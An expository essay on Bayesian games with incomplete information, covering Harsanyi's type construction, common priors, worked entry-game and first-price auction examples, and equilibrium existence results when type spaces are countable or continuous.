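# Bayesian games with incomplete information, and why they run into trouble when the opponent's possible types are not finite

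## Private information, types and Bayesian equilibrium

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of people or firms whose decisions affect one another and who do not all know the same things. A bidder at an auction knows what a painting is worth to them but can only guess what it is worth to the other bidders. A company deciding whether to enter a market does not know the costs of the company already there. Game theorists call the decision-makers players and what each receives a payoff. A game has incomplete information when some players do not know the others' payoffs, knowledge or beliefs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967-68), a series of three papers by the economist John Harsanyi, set out the standard treatment. His method also uses ideas from John Nash and Reinhard Selten, with whom he shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics.

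The method gives each player a set of possible "types", one for each state of private information the player might have, and assigns each type probabilities over the other players' types. An equilibrium gives every player a rule for choosing an action based on their type, such that no player of any type expects to gain by deviating alone. Harsanyi proved that an equilibrium exists when the sets of types and actions are finite, as *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic and Solan, 2024) recounts. But a firm's cost is often easier to describe as any number in an interval, and a full description of what players believe about each other's beliefs soon involves infinitely many possibilities. Harsanyi's proof does not cover those cases as it stands. Other proofs establish existence in some of them, but some games have no equilibrium, so it matters exactly where the proof relies on finiteness.

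### The regress of expectations

Before 1967, game theorists could handle imperfect information much better than incomplete information. Poker has imperfect information because players cannot see each other's hands, but it is a game of complete information because they all know the deck, the rules and the value of the chips. Two competing firms that do not know each other's costs have incomplete information. Neither can work out the profit the other would make from a given pair of prices, so neither fully knows the game. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) attributes incomplete information to a lack of common knowledge of the rules or of the players' preferences. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

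Harsanyi thought that the theory of games with incomplete information had made little progress because direct reasoning about them never stops. Suppose two players each know their own payoffs but not the other's. Player 1's choice depends on what they expect player 2's payoffs to be, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. Player 2 will likewise act on what they expect player 1's payoffs to be, so player 1 also needs a second-order expectation, which is a guess at what player 2 expects. Player 2 also has a view of what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, and player 1's guess at that view is a third-order expectation.

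A Bayesian, in the sense of Harsanyi's title, assigns a probability to everything they do not know and then maximizes their expected payoff. A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoff functions, a second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. Each player forms more of these expectations as the number of players grows, with n − 1 first-order and (n − 1)² second-order expectations in an n-player game, or 4 and 16 when there are five players. Robert Aumann had already shown that mathematicians could define these hierarchies of distributions properly. Harsanyi accepted this but objected that the resulting models would still be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

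### Types

Players may be unsure what their strategies will physically bring about, how someone values the results, or which strategies someone has available. Harsanyi began his solution by arguing that all of these reduce to uncertainty about payoffs. Supposing that an opponent lacks a strategy has the same consequences as supposing that the opponent has it but would never use it because the payoff would be so bad. An army that does not know how many guns the enemy owns can therefore describe its uncertainty in two ways. It can be unsure whether the enemy is able to fire two hundred guns, or how much damage the enemy would do by firing half of whatever it has.

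Harsanyi then collected everything that one player knows and the others may not know into a single object, and called each possible value of that object a type of the player. A player's type determines both the player's payoffs and the player's beliefs, which are probabilities over the other players' types. Since each of those types also comes with beliefs about types, a single layer of probabilities contains all the higher layers, and a modeler doesn't have to write out the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

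Manea's MIT lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, give the current definition. A Bayesian game has a set of players $N$ and a set $\Theta$ of states of nature, which are the facts that matter for payoffs. Each player $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$, a set of types $T_i$ and a payoff function $u_i(\theta, a)$, where $\theta$ is the state of nature and $a$ lists every player's action. Each type $t_i$ has a belief $p_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$, a probability distribution over the state of nature and the other players' types. The sets of types and these beliefs together form a type space. The function that takes each type to its belief is called the belief map, and Kojevnikov and Song (2025) also use this name in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*.

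A small entry game illustrates the parts of a Bayesian game. An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and at the same time the incumbent sets its price for the season. The incumbent is either tough or soft. A tough incumbent has costs so low that it earns more from a fighting price whether or not the entrant comes in, while a soft one earns more from an accommodating price in either case. The entrant gets 2 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and 0 if it stays out. The entrant has bought a market report that rates the danger of a price war as high or low, and the incumbent does not know which. So the entrant also has two types, "high" and "low", which have the same payoffs and differ only in what the entrant believes.

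### A first move by nature

So far the beliefs are part of the game's description. Harsanyi's other idea was to derive them from a lottery. Before anyone acts, a fictitious player called nature draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then learns only their own type. The lottery is one of the rules of this new game, so the players know the rules but not the full outcome of an earlier move, as in poker. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, introduces this conversion as Harsanyi's "trick". Harsanyi illustrated it with a price war between two firms. Two chance events fix the firms' costs and resources, two more fix how much each firm finds out about the other, and each firm observes only the two events that concern itself.

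The distribution from which nature draws is a common prior: one probability distribution $\pi$ over all states from which every type's belief follows by conditioning,

$$p_i(\theta, t_{-i} \mid t_i) = \frac{\pi(\theta, t_i, t_{-i})}{\pi(t_i)},$$

where $t_{-i}$ stands for the types of everyone except player $i$ and $\pi(t_i)$ is the total probability of type $t_i$. In the entry game let the prior be this:

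| | High signal | Low signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough incumbent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Soft incumbent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

An entrant with a high signal divides 0.4 by the column total of 0.5 and believes with probability 0.8 that the incumbent is tough. An entrant with a low signal believes this with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The incumbent does the same calculation along the rows, so a tough incumbent assigns probability 0.8 to a high signal and a soft one assigns it 0.2.

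The same four numbers in the table determine expectations of every higher order. A tough incumbent believes with probability 0.8 that it faces an entrant who is 80% sure of its toughness, and with probability 0.2 that it faces one who is 20% sure. An entrant with a high signal gives probability 0.8 to an incumbent with these beliefs, and 0.2 to a soft incumbent, whose probabilities are reversed.

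Beliefs are called consistent if some common prior could have produced them, and Harsanyi needed consistency to convert the original game into the lottery game. He called the two games "Bayes-equivalent" when they have the same strategies, types and payoffs, and every type's subjective belief equals the conditional probability in the lottery. He postulated that a player will decide the same way in both, reasoning that a Bayesian uses a subjective probability of 0.8 exactly as they would use a known frequency of 0.8. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he showed that when a common prior exists it is essentially unique, and recommended a consistent model unless there are special reasons against one. Critics dispute this preference for consistent models, though his theory also extends to inconsistent beliefs.

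The lottery need not have taken place. Harsanyi described it as a schematic picture of the social process that produced the players, seen by an outsider who knows only what all the players know in common. He admitted that this has an awkward implication: each player seems to exist for a moment without knowing who they are. Economists call this moment before the draw the ex ante stage. The interim stage comes after each player has learned only their own type. Manea remarks that in a model of incomplete information there is often no ex ante stage, and the players start at the interim stage.

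It is easy to see what the construction achieves when the lottery is real. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, imagines two gamblers betting on a die that someone has rolled in another room. One learns whether the result is odd or even, the other whether it is prime. Suppose the die shows 2. The gambler who hears "even" assigns probability 1/3 to each of 2, 4 and 6. They therefore assign probability 1/3 to the other gambler having heard "prime" and seeing a 1/3 chance of a result of four or more, and probability 2/3 to the other having heard "not prime" and seeing a 2/3 chance. Statisticians knew such examples before Harsanyi, and William Vickrey had used a model of this kind for auctions. Gul credits Harsanyi with the argument that every case of private information looks like the interim stage of such a lottery. Other theorists later made this claim precise by constructing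 the full belief hierarchies.

### Strategies and Bayesian equilibrium

A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action to each of a player's types. If it assigns probabilities over actions instead, it is a mixed or "behavioural" strategy. The entrant sees only one of the two signals, but its strategy has to cover both because the incumbent does not know which one the entrant saw and must plan for either.

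A Bayesian equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that every type's action is a best reply given that type's belief. Write $\sigma_i(t_i)$ for what type $t_i$ does and $\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})$ for what the others do. The condition is that for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

$$\sum_{\theta,\, t_{-i}} p_i(\theta, t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(\theta, \sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta,\, t_{-i}} p_i(\theta, t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(\theta, a_i, \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})\big).$$

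When strategies are mixed, $u_i$ is the expected payoff over the actions they may produce. The left side is the type's expected payoff from following its strategy, and the right side is its expected payoff from deviating while the other players keep to theirs.

In the entry game, a tough incumbent fights and a soft one accommodates, whatever they believe about the entrant. Suppose the entrant thinks the incumbent is tough with probability $q$. Entering then yields 2 with probability $1-q$ and −1 with probability $q$, for an average of $2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$. Staying out yields zero, so entering is better exactly when $q$ is below 2/3. After a high signal, $q$ is 0.8 and entering would yield −0.4 on average. After a low signal, $q$ is 0.2 and entering would yield 1.4. In the game's only Bayesian equilibrium, therefore, the entrant enters after a low signal and stays out after a high one, while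 the incumbent fights if tough and accommodates if soft.

One could also judge the entrant's plans ex ante, before the report arrives. Entering only on a low signal is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. Entering regardless is worth 0.5, never entering is worth 0, and entering only on a high signal is worth −0.2. The best plan ex ante is the one the two types choose separately, because the ex ante payoff is the average of the types' interim payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If some type with positive probability could do better, changing that type's action alone would raise the average. Manea states that, in general, every Bayesian equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the ex ante game, and that the two sets of equilibria coincide when every type has positive probability. Jacobovic and Solan call the ex ante version a Harsanyi equilibrium and reserve "Bayesian" for the interim one. In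 finite games a modeller can usually ignore the difference, since it can arise only from types with zero prior probability.

Even here, the definition assumes that each player correctly anticipates the others' rules, and nothing in the type space explains how. Battigalli writes of players who somehow "divinate" one another's decision functions. The ex ante view can also mislead where players bargain or make agreements. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), Harsanyi used a two-player cooperative game to show that the fully ex ante description often represents the situation poorly, because it treats players as if they committed themselves before learning their types, when they actually do so afterwards.

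### Common knowledge components

A state of the world, or simply a state, combines a state of nature with a type for each player. A type space may split into separate pieces, so that in any state in one piece, no player considers a state in another piece possible. The entry game has four states, tough-high, tough-low, soft-high and soft-low, and does not split in this way. Suppose the true state is tough-high. The entrant, with its high signal, cannot exclude soft-high, and the incumbent, being tough, cannot exclude tough-low. Both know that the state is not soft-low, but this is not common knowledge. The entrant thinks the state may be soft-high, in which case the incumbent would give soft-low a probability of 0.8, so the entrant does not know that the incumbent knows this. Chains of states that one player or the other cannot exclude connect all four states, so the players have common knowledge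 only that the state is one of the four.

A common knowledge component is a smallest set of states with the property that, whenever the true state is in the set, the players commonly know that it is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines common knowledge in two ways, by repeating "everyone knows that everyone knows" or by combining the players' information into a single coarser partition of the states. The cells of that partition are the components. The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states as a theorem that an event is common knowledge at a state exactly when it contains the whole component around that state. The entry game has a single component. If the market report never erred, so that tough-high and soft-low each had probability 0.5 and the mixed cases had probability 0, there would be two components with one state each.

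One can solve a game separately on each component, because no type inside a component gives any weight to states outside it, and so what happens elsewhere cannot affect its best reply. Harsanyi already wrote of decomposable games and their "component games". With finitely many components, choosing an equilibrium on each one and combining them gives an equilibrium of the whole game. Finiteness matters here because infinitely many components require infinitely many choices, and the players must still be able to compute expected payoffs under the combined strategies.

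### Existence of equilibrium in finite games

If the players, actions, types and states of nature are all finite in number, a Bayesian equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof turns the Bayesian game into an ordinary game and applies a theorem of John Nash, which *Pure Bayesian Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games with multidimensional vector Types* (2023) quotes: "Every finite strategic game has a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium." In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies.

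The conversion goes back to Selten's private suggestion to Harsanyi that every type be treated as a separate player. If player $i$ has $k_i$ types, then $k_i$ people share the role of player $i$, and the new game has $k_1 + \dots + k_n$ players. The entry game has four: a tough incumbent, a soft incumbent, an entrant with a high signal and an entrant with a low one. In Selten's version, each of them chooses an action, and a lottery then selects one person from each role to play their chosen action, while the rest receive nothing. The chance of selection multiplies a person's expected payoff by a positive constant, so it doesn't change their best replies. This is the first point where finiteness matters, because Nash's theorem is about games with finitely many players, and the new game has as many players as the old one had types.

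Each new player also needs a payoff. Manea gives type $t_i$ the expected payoff from the equilibrium condition, which is the sum of its payoffs over states of nature and rival types, weighted by $p_i(\theta, t_{-i} \mid t_i)$. This step uses finiteness a second time. A sum of finitely many numbers always exists, so the expected payoff is defined however the other types behave. With a continuum of rival types, an integral replaces the sum, and for some strategies of those types the integral is undefined.

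Nash's theorem now applies, and its proof uses finiteness a third time. A profile of mixed strategies in the new game is a finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed (it contains its boundary), bounded, and convex (it contains every weighted average of two of its members). Expected payoffs vary continuously over this set, so each player has at least one best reply to any profile, and a limit of best replies to a converging sequence of profiles is a best reply to the limit profile. Any weighted average of two best replies is also a best reply. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that some profile is a best reply to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. With infinitely many types, a strategy profile is no longer a finite list of numbers, and one first has to decide what it means for two profiles to be close. The theorem needs the set of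 strategies to be compact, a property that closed and bounded sets always have in finite dimensions. A loose notion of closeness keeps the set compact but may make payoffs discontinuous, while a strict notion can keep payoffs continuous but lose compactness.

To return to the original game, let $\sigma_i(t_i)$ be whatever the new player $t_i$ does in the Nash equilibrium. No $t_i$ can gain by deviating, which is the inequality that defines Bayesian equilibrium, type by type, so the proof is complete. The proof also uses finiteness in a fourth way that is easy to overlook. The equilibrium actions of the separate types must together form a legitimate strategy for player $i$, and on a finite type set any assignment of actions to types does. *Meta-Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2026) notes that with finite type spaces "measurability issues are trivial".

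The argument does not require a common prior, because it uses each type's own belief, whether or not those beliefs are consistent with one another. Harsanyi noted this advantage of Selten's version in a footnote. A property of finite type spaces, pointed out by Kojevnikov and Song in their study of games without a common prior, helps explain it. The uniform distribution on a finite set gives every combination of types positive probability, so no type can assign positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the uniform distribution. On an infinite set, there may be no single distribution that gives positive probability to every event that some type considers possible, especially if several players observe the same number drawn from a continuum.

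Finiteness of the actions, by contrast, matters less. Manea gives a version of the theorem in which each player picks from a closed, bounded and convex set of numbers or vectors, such as all prices between 0 and 100. The set of states of nature may also be infinite if it is compact. Payoffs must be continuous and concave in the player's own action (a concave curve never bends upward). An equilibrium then exists even without mixing, but the set of types is still finite.

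### Countable, uncountable, measurable

A set is countable if one can list its members so that each appears after finitely many steps. Every finite set is countable, and so is the set of whole numbers. A set is uncountable if no such list exists. The standard example is the set of numbers between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers, one can construct a new number whose nth decimal digit is a 5 or a 6, chosen to differ from the nth digit of the nth number on the list. The new number is between 0 and 1 but appears nowhere on the list. An interval of numbers like this is called a continuum.

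At most ten types can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on, so one can list all the types that have positive probability. If a player has uncountably many types, then all but countably many of them have probability zero, and often every one does. Conditioning on a type of probability zero means dividing zero by zero. Harsanyi observed that the quotient loses its clear meaning when the denominator is zero, and rewrote the relation as a product, in which the prior equals the belief of a type times the probability of that type. The product always makes sense, but if a type has probability zero, the equation holds no matter what that type believes.

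The ex ante and interim conditions differ for the same reason. A strategy can satisfy the ex ante condition even if some types make mistakes, provided their total probability is zero. Manea prefers the interim definition because a continuum of types gives the ex ante game many spurious equilibria that differ only on such types. Authors who assume a common prior often require best replies from "almost every" type, meaning all types outside some set of probability zero. Kojevnikov and Song require them from every type because, they argue, without a common prior there is no agreed distribution for deciding which types can be ignored.

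Measurability concerns which sets have a probability. Suppose an incumbent's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The types with costs below 0.3 then have probability 0.3, and the same principle assigns a probability to any set built from intervals by ordinary means. But mathematicians can prove that some sets of numbers are so scattered that this principle cannot consistently assign them a probability. A strategy is measurable if, for each action, the set of types that choose it has a probability. When the actions form a continuum, a corresponding condition applies to sets of actions. "Fight if the cost is below 0.3" is measurable, and so is practically any rule that someone could write down.

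If the incumbent's strategy is measurable, the entrant can compute the chance of a fight and its own expected payoff. If the types that fight formed one of the scattered sets, that chance would be undefined, and so would the entrant's best reply. But each type of incumbent considers only its own payoff when choosing a best reply. When many types are indifferent between fighting and accommodating, they can split between the two in any pattern, and the equilibrium condition alone does not guarantee that the pattern is measurable.

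## Four ways a set of types can fail to be finite, and when this does no harm

The incumbent in the entry game is either tough or soft. A modeller who finds this too crude can enlarge the set of types in several ways. A type could be the number of price wars the incumbent can afford, which is a whole number, so the types form a countable list. It could instead be the incumbent's unit cost, which can be any number between 0 and 1, so the types form a continuum. Economists usually treat buyers' valuations, profits and time as continuous too.

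A type can also be an entire belief hierarchy. Even when the only fact in doubt is whether demand is high or low, there are infinitely many hierarchies, because the first-order belief alone can be any number between 0 and 1. Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, point out that a game with two players and two actions each can require a continuum of states if the players' beliefs interact richly enough. The set of hierarchies has as many members as an interval, but it is harder to work with. A modeller who uses costs as types can choose convenient beliefs for each type, whereas a hierarchy already specifies the beliefs.

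Finally, the incumbent may have a plan that the entrant has never thought of. Nobody can then write down the set of types, so the entrant has nothing to assign probabilities to. This difficulty has little to do with how many types there are.

Harsanyi's proof covers only finite sets of types, but Bayesian games with infinitely many types can also have equilibria. Games with countably many types have a measurable equilibrium whenever payoffs are well behaved, and so do games with a continuum of types under a condition that most economic applications satisfy. Some games with a continuum of types have none, as Robert Simon showed in 2003.

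### An auction with a continuum of values

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose there are two bidders. Each knows their own value $v$ for the object and believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever their own value is. Winning with a bid of $b$ yields $v - b$, and losing yields nothing. A lower bid makes winning more profitable but less likely.

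To find an equilibrium, suppose that both bidders use the same increasing rule $\beta$, so that a bidder with value $v$ bids $\beta(v)$. A bidder with value $v$ could also imitate someone with value $x$ by bidding $\beta(x)$. That bid wins if the rival's value is below $x$, which has probability $x$, so its expected payoff is $(v - \beta(x))\,x$. In equilibrium, imitating someone else must not pay, so this expression has to be largest at $x = v$. Setting its derivative to zero there gives

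$$\beta(v) + v\,\beta'(v) = v.$$

The left side is the derivative of $v\,\beta(v)$, and the right side is the derivative of $v^2/2$. Both functions are zero at $v = 0$, so they are equal, and each bidder bids half their value, $\beta(v) = v/2$.

A zero derivative does not guarantee a maximum, so the result needs a check. If the rival bids half their value, a bid $b$ of at most 1/2 wins with probability $2b$ and has an expected payoff of $2b(v-b)$, which is a parabola in $b$ with its peak at $v/2$. Bids above 1/2 are worse than a bid of exactly 1/2, which also wins for certain and costs less. Each type's only best bid is therefore $v/2$. A bidder with a value of 0.8, for example, bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 0.32.

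The steps that need finiteness in the general proof cause no trouble here. The chance of winning is the length of an interval, so the expected payoffs exist. No type is indifferent between two bids, so types cannot split between them in an unmeasurable pattern. The calculation produces the equilibrium directly, without a fixed-point theorem.

The auction is harder to solve with only two possible values. Suppose each bidder's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No equilibrium now has every type making a definite bid. If a bidder with value 1 were sure to bid some amount below 1, a rival with value 1 would bid slightly more. If the bidder were sure to bid 1, they would earn nothing and would do better with a tiny bid that beats a rival with value 0. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 randomizes over bids between 0 and 1/2, bidding at most $b$ with probability $b/(1-b)$. Any bid in that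 range wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{b}{1-b} = \tfrac{1}{2(1-b)}$ and yields 1/2 on average. With a continuum of values, nobody needs to randomize, because the variation in the rival's value already makes their bid unpredictable. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, cites advice from Roger Myerson's textbook that infinite type sets are often easier to analyse than large finite ones, but adds that modellers who follow it can no longer assume an equilibrium exists.

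### Countably many types

Most games with infinitely many types have no neat solution like $v/2$, so we need a general existence proof. The proof for finitely many types still works, with small changes, when there are countably many types and finitely many actions. We number each player's types 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a strategy is an infinite list with one mixed action for each type. We say that a sequence of strategies converges if each type's mixed action converges, even if the speed differs across types.

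The set of strategies is compact under this notion of closeness. In a space of this kind, this means that every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. In any sequence of strategies, the mixed actions of type 1 lie in a closed and bounded set of finite dimension, so they converge along some subsequence. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the mixed actions of type 2 also converge, and so on through the list of types. The mixed action of every type converges along the diagonal sequence, which consists of the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on.

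Expected payoffs are also continuous if the payoffs are bounded. Suppose payoffs lie between −10 and 10, and a player believes with probability $2^{-n}$ that the rival is of type $n$. The types after the tenth have a total probability of 1/1024, so changes in their actions can change the expected payoff by at most 20/1024, or about 0.02. The mixed actions of the first ten types converge, so their contribution to the expected payoff converges too. Counting more types among the first group makes the possible error from the rest as small as one likes.

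An equilibrium exists by Irving Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional compact convex sets. Every assignment of actions to types is measurable on a countable set, so measurability causes no difficulty. Hellman and Levy therefore treat existence on a countable state space as a standard result.

Only the types have to be countable, not the states of nature. Hellman and Levy describe players who measure a quantity between 0 and 1 with limited accuracy. Each player learns only that it lies in some interval whose endpoints are fractions. There are countably many such intervals, so each player can receive only countably many signals, and an equilibrium exists even though the quantity ranges over a continuum.

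### Unbounded stakes

The continuity argument relied on a bound on payoffs, and without one even a countable list can cause trouble. Suppose the entrant believes with probability $2^{-n}$ that the incumbent is of type $n$, and that a price war with type $n$ would cost the entrant $3^n$. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\, 3^{n} = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + \dots,$$

which grows without limit. The entrant can't compare two ways of entering if both have an infinite expected loss, even if one of them costs one unit more than the other against every type. If the even-numbered types brought gains of $3^n$ instead of losses, there would be infinite gains to set against infinite losses, and the expectation would not exist at all. The equilibrium condition compares expected payoffs, so in such a game one cannot even state it.

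Unbounded payoffs don't always have this effect. Stakes of $1.5^n$ also grow without limit, but under the same beliefs their expectation is 3. It also matters whose type determines the stakes. If a player of type $n$ has $3^n$ at stake, whatever the rival's type, the player compares only finite numbers, because they know their own type when they act. Only the ex ante average over types is infinite.

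Kojevnikov and Song use this distinction in their existence theorem, which allows unbounded payoffs as long as each type's payoffs have a finite bound that does not depend on the actions, the state of nature or the rivals' types. If the average of these bounds over a player's types is infinite, they change the weights to make it finite. For a player whose own stakes are $3^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, they replace the weights $2^{-n}$ with weights proportional to $2^{-n}/(1+3^n)$. The weights are used only to add up the payoffs of a player's different types, so changing them does not affect any type's beliefs. The theorem's assumption excludes stakes that grow without limit in the rival's type, including harmless ones like $1.5^n$. *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies games with a common prior and instead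 requires the bound to have a finite average under that prior. This condition admits the $1.5^n$ stakes but excludes the player with stakes of $3^n$.

### Coordination on a shared number

With a continuum of types, expected payoffs can be discontinuous even when payoffs are bounded. *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies* (Stinchcombe, 2011) gives an example that goes back to Paul Milgrom, Robert Weber and Kevin Cotter. Two players see the same number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and then each chooses left or right. They get 10 each if both choose left, 2 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ.

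If the interval is cut into $2^n$ equal pieces and both players go left and right on alternate pieces, they always match. Half the time they match on left and half on right, so each earns 6 on average. As $n$ grows, the share of types that go left in any fixed part of the interval approaches one half. Keeping the set of strategies compact requires a loose notion of closeness that depends only on such average shares. In this sense, the strategies converge to tossing a fair coin whatever the number is. But two players who toss separate coins match on left a quarter of the time and on right a quarter of the time, so each player's average payoff drops from 6 to 3 in the limit.

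The fixed-point proof does not work with such jumps, which occur here because both players see the same number. If each saw a separate, independent number, the alternating strategies would match only by chance, and the payoff would be 3 for every $n$ and in the limit.

### Absolute continuity of information

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that an equilibrium exists if the players' information does not overlap in this way. Let $\pi$ be the common prior over the players' types, and let $\pi_i$ be the distribution it implies for player $i$'s type alone. Imagine that a separate lottery drew each player's type from $\pi_i$, independently of the others. Absolute continuity of information is the condition that any event with probability zero under these independent lotteries also has probability zero under the prior:

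$$(\pi_1 \times \dots \times \pi_n)(E) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(E) = 0.$$

Equivalently, the prior must have a density $q$ with respect to the independent lotteries. The density is how many times more likely a combination of types is than it would be if the types were independent. In the entry game, tough-high has a prior probability of 0.4. Independent draws would give it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its density is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. As He and colleagues explain, one can multiply every payoff by the density and then treat the types as independent. An entrant who enters after a high signal loses 1 against a tough incumbent, which contributes 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 to its ex ante payoff. With independent draws and weighted payoffs, the contribution is 0.25 × 1.6 × (−1), which is also −0.4.

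When types are drawn independently, fine patterns in two players' strategies can't be correlated with each other. A density can make some regions of type combinations more likely than others, but it can't match patterns that become ever finer, so payoffs become continuous.

The condition still allows types to be correlated. *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) includes a case where students' types are drawn from a distribution without replacement, so no two students have the same type. This is the same as drawing the types independently and discarding any draw with a repetition, which cannot give positive probability to an event that had probability zero. The condition also doesn't restrict how the parts of one player's type are related. It does exclude cases like the shared number, where the two types are equal with probability one, because two independent draws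 from a continuum are equal with probability zero.

Under this condition, Milgrom and Weber's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any game with finitely many players, compact action sets, and bounded, equicontinuous payoffs. Payoffs are equicontinuous if small changes in actions change them only slightly, with a common bound across types. This is always true when there are finitely many actions. In *Bob Weber's Memories*, Weber calls the result the first relatively general existence theorem for continuous distributions of types.

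The theorem uses "distributional" strategies, which are joint probability distributions over a player's type and action whose distribution over types is the prior. Such a strategy describes what an observer would see over many plays of the game, and it determines what each type does except on a set of types with probability zero. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger result directly for behavioural strategies. His version needs no notion of distance between types, and payoffs only have to be continuous in actions for each combination of types. Stinchcombe notes that Balder generalized nearly everything in the original theorem except the condition on information.

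The equilibrium may require players to randomize. In an example by Ali Khan, Kali Rath and Yeneng Sun, which He and colleagues recount, two players have independent, uniformly distributed types and choose numbers between −1 and 1. Payoffs are continuous, so an equilibrium exists, but none exists in which every type chooses a definite action. He and colleagues trace the problem to types that carry no information beyond what matters for payoffs. If a type also includes enough detail irrelevant to payoffs, a player can base the choice of action on that detail instead of randomizing.

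The first-price auction has a simple solution, but it does not satisfy the theorem's conditions because payoffs jump when bids tie. A bidder who raises a tied bid slightly wins for certain instead of half the time. Later authors extended the existence results to many games with such jumps, but He and colleagues report that the extended results still assume absolute continuity.

Adam Meirowitz avoided the loose notion of closeness altogether by considering only strategies in which the action varies continuously with the type. If there is a common limit on how sharply these strategies can respond to a change of type, the set of strategies is compact even when closeness means being close at every type. The limit rules out alternating strategies with ever finer pieces. Meirowitz thought this condition likely to fail or hard to verify in applications. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria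 and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2018) extends his work and shows that the condition holds when, for instance, payoffs are strongly concave in a player's own action, meaning that they curve downward by at least a fixed amount.

### Existence without a common prior

Milgrom and Weber's condition refers to a common prior, so it has no meaning when the players' beliefs are inconsistent. Kojevnikov and Song replace it with a condition on the beliefs themselves. Write $\nu_0$ for a probability distribution over states of nature and $\nu_i$ for one over player $i$'s types. Beliefs satisfy absolute continuity if one can choose these distributions so that, for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$,

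$$\nu_{-i}(E) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i(E \mid t_i) = 0,$$

where $\nu_{-i}$ draws the state of nature and the other players' types independently from their distributions. The distributions do not have to represent anyone's opinion. They only have to give positive probability to every event that some type of some player considers possible.

In one example, two players each observe a real number. Player $i$, having observed $t_i$, believes that the other's number follows a bell curve with mean $r t_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A common prior exists only if the two variances are equal. Under a common prior, multiplying player 1's belief by some function of $t_1$ must give the same result as multiplying player 2's belief by some function of $t_2$. The logarithms of the two beliefs contain the terms $r t_1 t_2/\sigma_1^2$ and $r t_1 t_2/\sigma_2^2$, and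 if these differ, factors that each depend on only one of the numbers cannot remove the difference. But the new condition holds whatever the variances are, because all bell curves assign probability zero to the same sets of numbers. The condition can be met by using an independent standard bell curve for each player's number.

To prove existence, Kojevnikov and Song construct a "surrogate game". They take distributions $\nu_i$ that satisfy the condition and let each player maximize the average of their types' expected payoffs, weighted by $\nu_i$. Each type keeps its original belief. By absolute continuity, these beliefs have densities with respect to independent draws of the types, so multiplying each player's payoffs by that player's density gives a game with independent types. Each player has their own density, instead of the single density $q$ that a common prior would give, and this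 is how the players' disagreement enters a game with a single prior. Independent types satisfy Milgrom and Weber's condition, so if payoffs are continuous in actions, Balder's theorem gives an equilibrium of the surrogate game.

In that equilibrium, each player's strategy maximizes an average payoff over types, so some types may not be playing a best reply, provided that their total weight under $\nu_i$ is zero. Kojevnikov and Song let each of these types switch to a best reply, in a measurable way. The switch doesn't change any other player's expected payoff, because the types that switched have weight zero and, by absolute continuity, every type of every other player also gives them probability zero. Every type is now playing a best reply, as Bayesian equilibrium requires.

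The theorem also covers some discontinuous payoffs, including those of firms that compete in quantities and pay a fixed cost if they produce anything. That game has an equilibrium even if the firms disagree about the distribution of costs and demand.

If every player has countably many types, the condition always holds. We can give the $n$th type on each player's list a positive weight, such as one proportional to $2^{-n}$, so that every nonempty set of types has positive probability. For the state of nature, we can mix the beliefs of all the types, since there are only countably many of them. Kojevnikov and Song conclude that their condition is restrictive only when some player has uncountably many types.

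### When everybody sees the same signal

A continuum of types can easily violate the condition. In another of Kojevnikov and Song's examples, all players observe a public signal $w$ between 0 and 1, and each also observes a private number. Each player is certain that the others have seen the same value of $w$. To satisfy the condition, the distribution over a rival's types would have to give positive probability to every value of $w$, which is impossible with uncountably many values. Stinchcombe expects such signals to be common, since competing firms often observe the same input prices and market news. If the signal is a price in whole cents, however, it has only countably many values and does not violate the condition by itself.

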